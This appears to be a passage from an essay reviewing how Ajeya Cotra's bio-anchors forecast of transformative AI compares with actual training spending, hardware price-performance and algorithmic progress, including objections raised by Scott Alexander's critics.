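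Between 2020 and 2025, spending grew about 2.6 times as much as Cotra projected but still ended below her path. Her forecast was therefore too low for growth over the whole period and too high for the level in 2025, and reviewers reach opposite conclusions depending on which they look at. The gap between actual and projected spending narrowed almost entirely before GPT-4, though the early part of this trend is uncertain because the series starts with GPT-3, whereas Cotra was also counting unreleased runs.

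### Four ways to compare growth

The largest estimate of the spending error comes from Epoch AI's headline trends, in which training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and training costs grow by a factor of 3.5. Dividing the first factor by the second implies that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.43 a year.

Compared with Cotra's rates after 2025, 1.41 for spending and 1.32 for price-performance, actual spending grew 2.5 times as fast and price-performance 1.08 times as fast:

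ln 2.5 ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 1.08) ≈ 92%

On this comparison, spending explains 92% of the gap. Changing the projected rates, or the runs that define the actual ones, gives very different answers:

| Actual growth per year (spending × price-performance) | Projected growth per year | Spending ratio | Price-performance ratio | Spending's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 1.43, frontier models since 2020 | 1.41 × 1.32, after 2025 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 92% |
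| 3.5 × 1.43, frontier models since 2020 | 1.88 × 1.22, from 2021 to 2025 | 1.9 | 1.17 | 79% |
| 3.5 × 1.43, frontier models since 2020 | 4.0 × 1.22, spending doubling every six months | 0.88 | 1.17 | The errors offset |
| 1.89 × 1.68, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 1.88 × 1.22, from 2021 to 2025 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1% |

The first row is unfair to Cotra because it applies the slower growth she forecast for after 2025 to data that mostly come from before the end of that year. She expected spending to rise rapidly to $1 billion and then more slowly, so the comparison counts the rapid rise she predicted as an error.

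The third row uses the six-month doubling time that links AlphaStar's cost to the $1 billion run, and actual spending grew slightly more slowly than that. This comparison fairly tests the trend Cotra thought she was extending, but it is a worse test of her forecast for the largest run, because she put the largest run of 2020 well above AlphaStar.

The remaining source of disagreement is the rates between 2021 and 2025. Most of the gap is due to spending if the rates come from the broad trend (second row), but almost all of it is due to price-performance if they come from the record runs (fourth row). The results differ largely because the broad trend includes the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when spending was catching up with the projection, and the record runs start after that jump. For August 2022 to May 2025, the record runs are the better comparison for Cotra's forecast, which was of the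 cost of the single largest run.

It is also sensitive to errors in two cost estimates. If Grok 4 cost twice its estimate and GPT-4's estimate is right, spending's share rises from 1% to about 78%. The broad trend covers more models, but its 1.43 for annual price-performance growth comes from dividing estimated compute growth by estimated cost growth, so it carries the error in both. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4 to 6 times a year. If cost growth is held at 3.5 times a year, price-performance growth ranges from 1.14 to 1.71 times a year, and spending's share in the first row ranges from 119% to 78%.

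### What the 2026 data add

Cotra's slower rates apply only from the end of 2025, so 2026 is the first year available for testing them. A trend fitted to data since 2020 is a poor measure of growth in a single year. The growth rate between record-setting runs is also hard to use, because it depends on the end date. The most expensive run on Poleg's chart cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. If that run was Grok 4, the cost grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between the two release dates. The rate falls to 2.0 if the period is extended to July 2026, only because no one has published a higher estimate since Grok 4's release.

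Chip sales may be a better guide to growth in the largest runs than the trend of 5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If the largest runs grow at the same pace, they will still outgrow Cotra's projection of 1.87 times a year. Chip performance per dollar is rising by 49% a year, so spending would need to grow 1.7 times a year and would account for 58% of the gap in growth. On a log scale, the whole gap would be only about 30% as large as the 5-times-a-year trend implies, because the ratio of compute to the projection would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

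Rental prices also suggest a larger role for spending. An H100 renter got less computation per dollar in May 2026 than a year earlier, while Cotra projected that computation per dollar would keep rising. If rents stay high, larger training runs will require larger budgets.

### Why algorithms affect the date but not the size of the run

Algorithmic progress contributes nothing to the gap in physical compute, because Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP is a count of the operations used in training, regardless of how good xAI's algorithms were.

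Cotra's date, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes, depends on algorithms as well as on compute prices and budgets, because better algorithms lower the compute a transformative model requires. With constant growth, the time until a developer can afford that compute is:

years = log(required compute ÷ affordable compute) ÷ log(physical growth × algorithmic growth)

Alexander describes the distance as about twelve orders of magnitude. A simplified calculation with that distance shows how much each correction matters:

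| Growth rates used | Physical × algorithmic growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 1.87 × 1.3 | 31 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.87 × 3.0 | 16 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 | 18 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 × 3.0 | 12 |

Correcting algorithms brings the date forward by 15 years, slightly more than the 13 years from correcting physical growth alone. The calculation leaves out the faster growth Cotra assumed before 2025, which would reduce the error in physical growth, and her ceilings on each factor. She allowed algorithms to improve by only two to five orders of magnitude in total, depending on the anchor. If they improved threefold each year, they would reach the lowest ceiling in about four years, so raising the rate without raising the ceiling would change some of her results very little.

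Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models. By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because AlexNet's task was easy and left less room for improvement than frontier AI does.

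The actual rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and market forces. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate. A commenter objected that the result depends on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

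### Objections to blaming algorithms

Crox's results weaken Alexander's diagnosis. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes to reach that date. Updating the growth rates for both physical compute and algorithms moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the compute required for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, because Crox judged that existing systems could already automate some AI research.

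*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also criticizes the estimate of required compute. One of Cotra's anchors counts the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. The essay treats this as a sign that the method had become unrealistic. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that the average is stable, but the most plausible anchor could still be wrong.

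No one can settle the disagreement from the date alone. At Cotra's original growth rates, lowering the required compute by about eight orders of magnitude would also bring forward the date when training runs reach it to around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who kept Cotra's framework but used his own estimate of the requirement, reached a median of about 2030 that way. Nobody has yet built a transformative model by Cotra's definition, so her "error" is still only the difference between her forecast and newer ones.

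The essay's other objection is that Alexander overlooks test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before answering. Test-time compute let developers improve their models without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Cotra's method in 2021, replied to Alexander that he had expected this kind of change to invalidate the forecast. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the essay partly agrees with Alexander, arguing that test-time compute provided about two years of progress at low cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

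Another reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that she would have adjusted some other input if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that she had almost no other data on algorithms to choose from. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update shortened her timeline through several other changes, so the model had room for adjustment.

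Finally, algorithmic progress and growth in physical compute partly overlap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some innovations help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, so faster growth in physical compute can speed up measured algorithmic progress. Algorithms can also increase physical compute. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer needed so much memory for long texts that chip utilization would fall almost to zero. An algorithm that fixes this lets the same chips perform more FLOP per dollar, and that gain belongs in the physical count.
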